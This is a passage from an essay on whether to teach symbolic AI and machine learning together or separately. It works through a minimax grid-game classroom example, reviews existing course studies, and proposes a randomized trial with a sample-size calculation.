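Min will always leave the smaller number, so Max should keep the bottom row. The program gets this right every time and needs no examples.

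In the second class, students train a model to make the same choice from data. They generate thousands of random 2 × 2 grids, use the minimax program to label each with the right row, and fit a weighted sum to the results. A number's position within its row doesn't matter, so the weights within each row end up nearly equal, and the model picks the row with the larger total. In the example, it picks the top row and loses. If the numbers are random decimals between 0 and 1, the row with the larger total is the right choice exactly five times in six.

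More examples won't improve on that, but hidden units will. If the numbers in a row are a and b, a unit that outputs a − b when a is larger, and 0 otherwise, lets the network calculate the smaller number by subtracting that output from a. Students can add a few such units and see how close training gets to the perfect answer.

So far search has worked much better, because the game has exact rules and a tiny tree. In the third class, the teacher replaces the printed numbers with photographs of handwritten digits. Minimax needs numbers as input, and nobody can write good rules for reading handwriting. Students train a network to recognise the digits and pass the results to their minimax program. If the network reads 98% of digits correctly, it will read all sixteen in a 4 × 4 grid correctly only about 72% of the time. Some of the mistakes won't affect the move, and students can work out which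 ones do.

They could also train one network to choose the move directly from the photographs. That would probably take many more labelled grids, and when the network chose badly, they couldn't easily tell whether it had misread a digit or misjudged the position.

### What anyone has measured

No published study appears to compare how much students learn in joint and separate courses. Li offers student projects and exit surveys as evidence but gives no figures for them, and Pisan makes no claims about learning.

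The Georgia Tech study comes closest in method. Reddig and colleagues kept the projects and exams the same but replaced lectures with games, group programming and short written reflections. They compared student surveys from the spring lecture course (about 300 students) and the new summer version (about 50). The odds of reporting higher attendance were 6.8 times as great in the summer, and summer students also rated the course as more effective.

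The survey found no significant difference in how much students thought they had learned, but it may have been too small to detect one. Only about a quarter of the students replied, which is roughly a dozen people in the summer. The estimate for learning favoured the new version, with odds 2.2 times as great, but the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 6.5. Scores on the identical exams would be better evidence than what students remember learning. Even a clear difference would not be evidence for or against joint courses, because both versions covered the same topics in the same order.

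*Integrating machine learning concepts into undergraduate classes* (2022) compared two ways of adding machine learning to existing courses, through workshops or in class alongside the usual material, and measured learning with quizzes at the beginning and end of term. Students preferred the in-class version, but those who took the workshops improved more. This slightly favours separate teaching, though the study didn't involve symbolic AI. It also suggests caution in judging a joint course by how much students like it.

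### A trial that would settle it

A proper trial would assign students by lottery to one of three versions of a two-term course, with the same teachers and the same number of hours:

- a joint version, in which students solve each main problem by both symbolic and learned methods
- a separate version, with one term of symbolic AI and one of machine learning, and the order decided by another lottery
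- a version with two terms of machine learning and no symbolic AI

The "archaic" reviewer wants to know whether to teach symbolic AI at all, but without the third group, the trial could only show how to teach it.

Every student would take the same tests before and after. One could be a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test of the central ideas in a subject. *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?* (2026) mentions that one exists for AI and that teachers have used such tests to compare ways of teaching mechanics. Students should also take a separate exam on each tradition, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in the other.

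The most important test would use unfamiliar problems, such as a hospital rota, a pile of handwritten forms, and a delivery service that has to read addresses and plan routes. Students would choose a method, defend the choice and build something that works. Examiners wouldn't know which version of the course a student had taken. Students should be allowed to use AI tools on only half the problems, since a student who can't choose a method unaided may do well with a language model's advice. Repeating the test a year later would show what students had retained.

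The trial would have to be fairly large. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each of the three groups would need about 175 students, or 525 in all. With Pisan's class of 46 split in two, a trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The trial would need even more students if whole classes, rather than individual students, entered the lottery.

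If the joint group did best on the unfamiliar problems without falling behind in machine learning, departments would have a good reason to combine the courses. If the joint and separate groups did equally well, departments could choose whichever was easier to staff. If the students who had learned no symbolic AI did as well as the others once they could use AI tools, it would be hard to justify requiring symbolic AI for people who only want to build applications. A single large university could start with the first two groups, since splitting a course the size of Georgia Tech's in half would make it possible to detect a difference of about 0.32.
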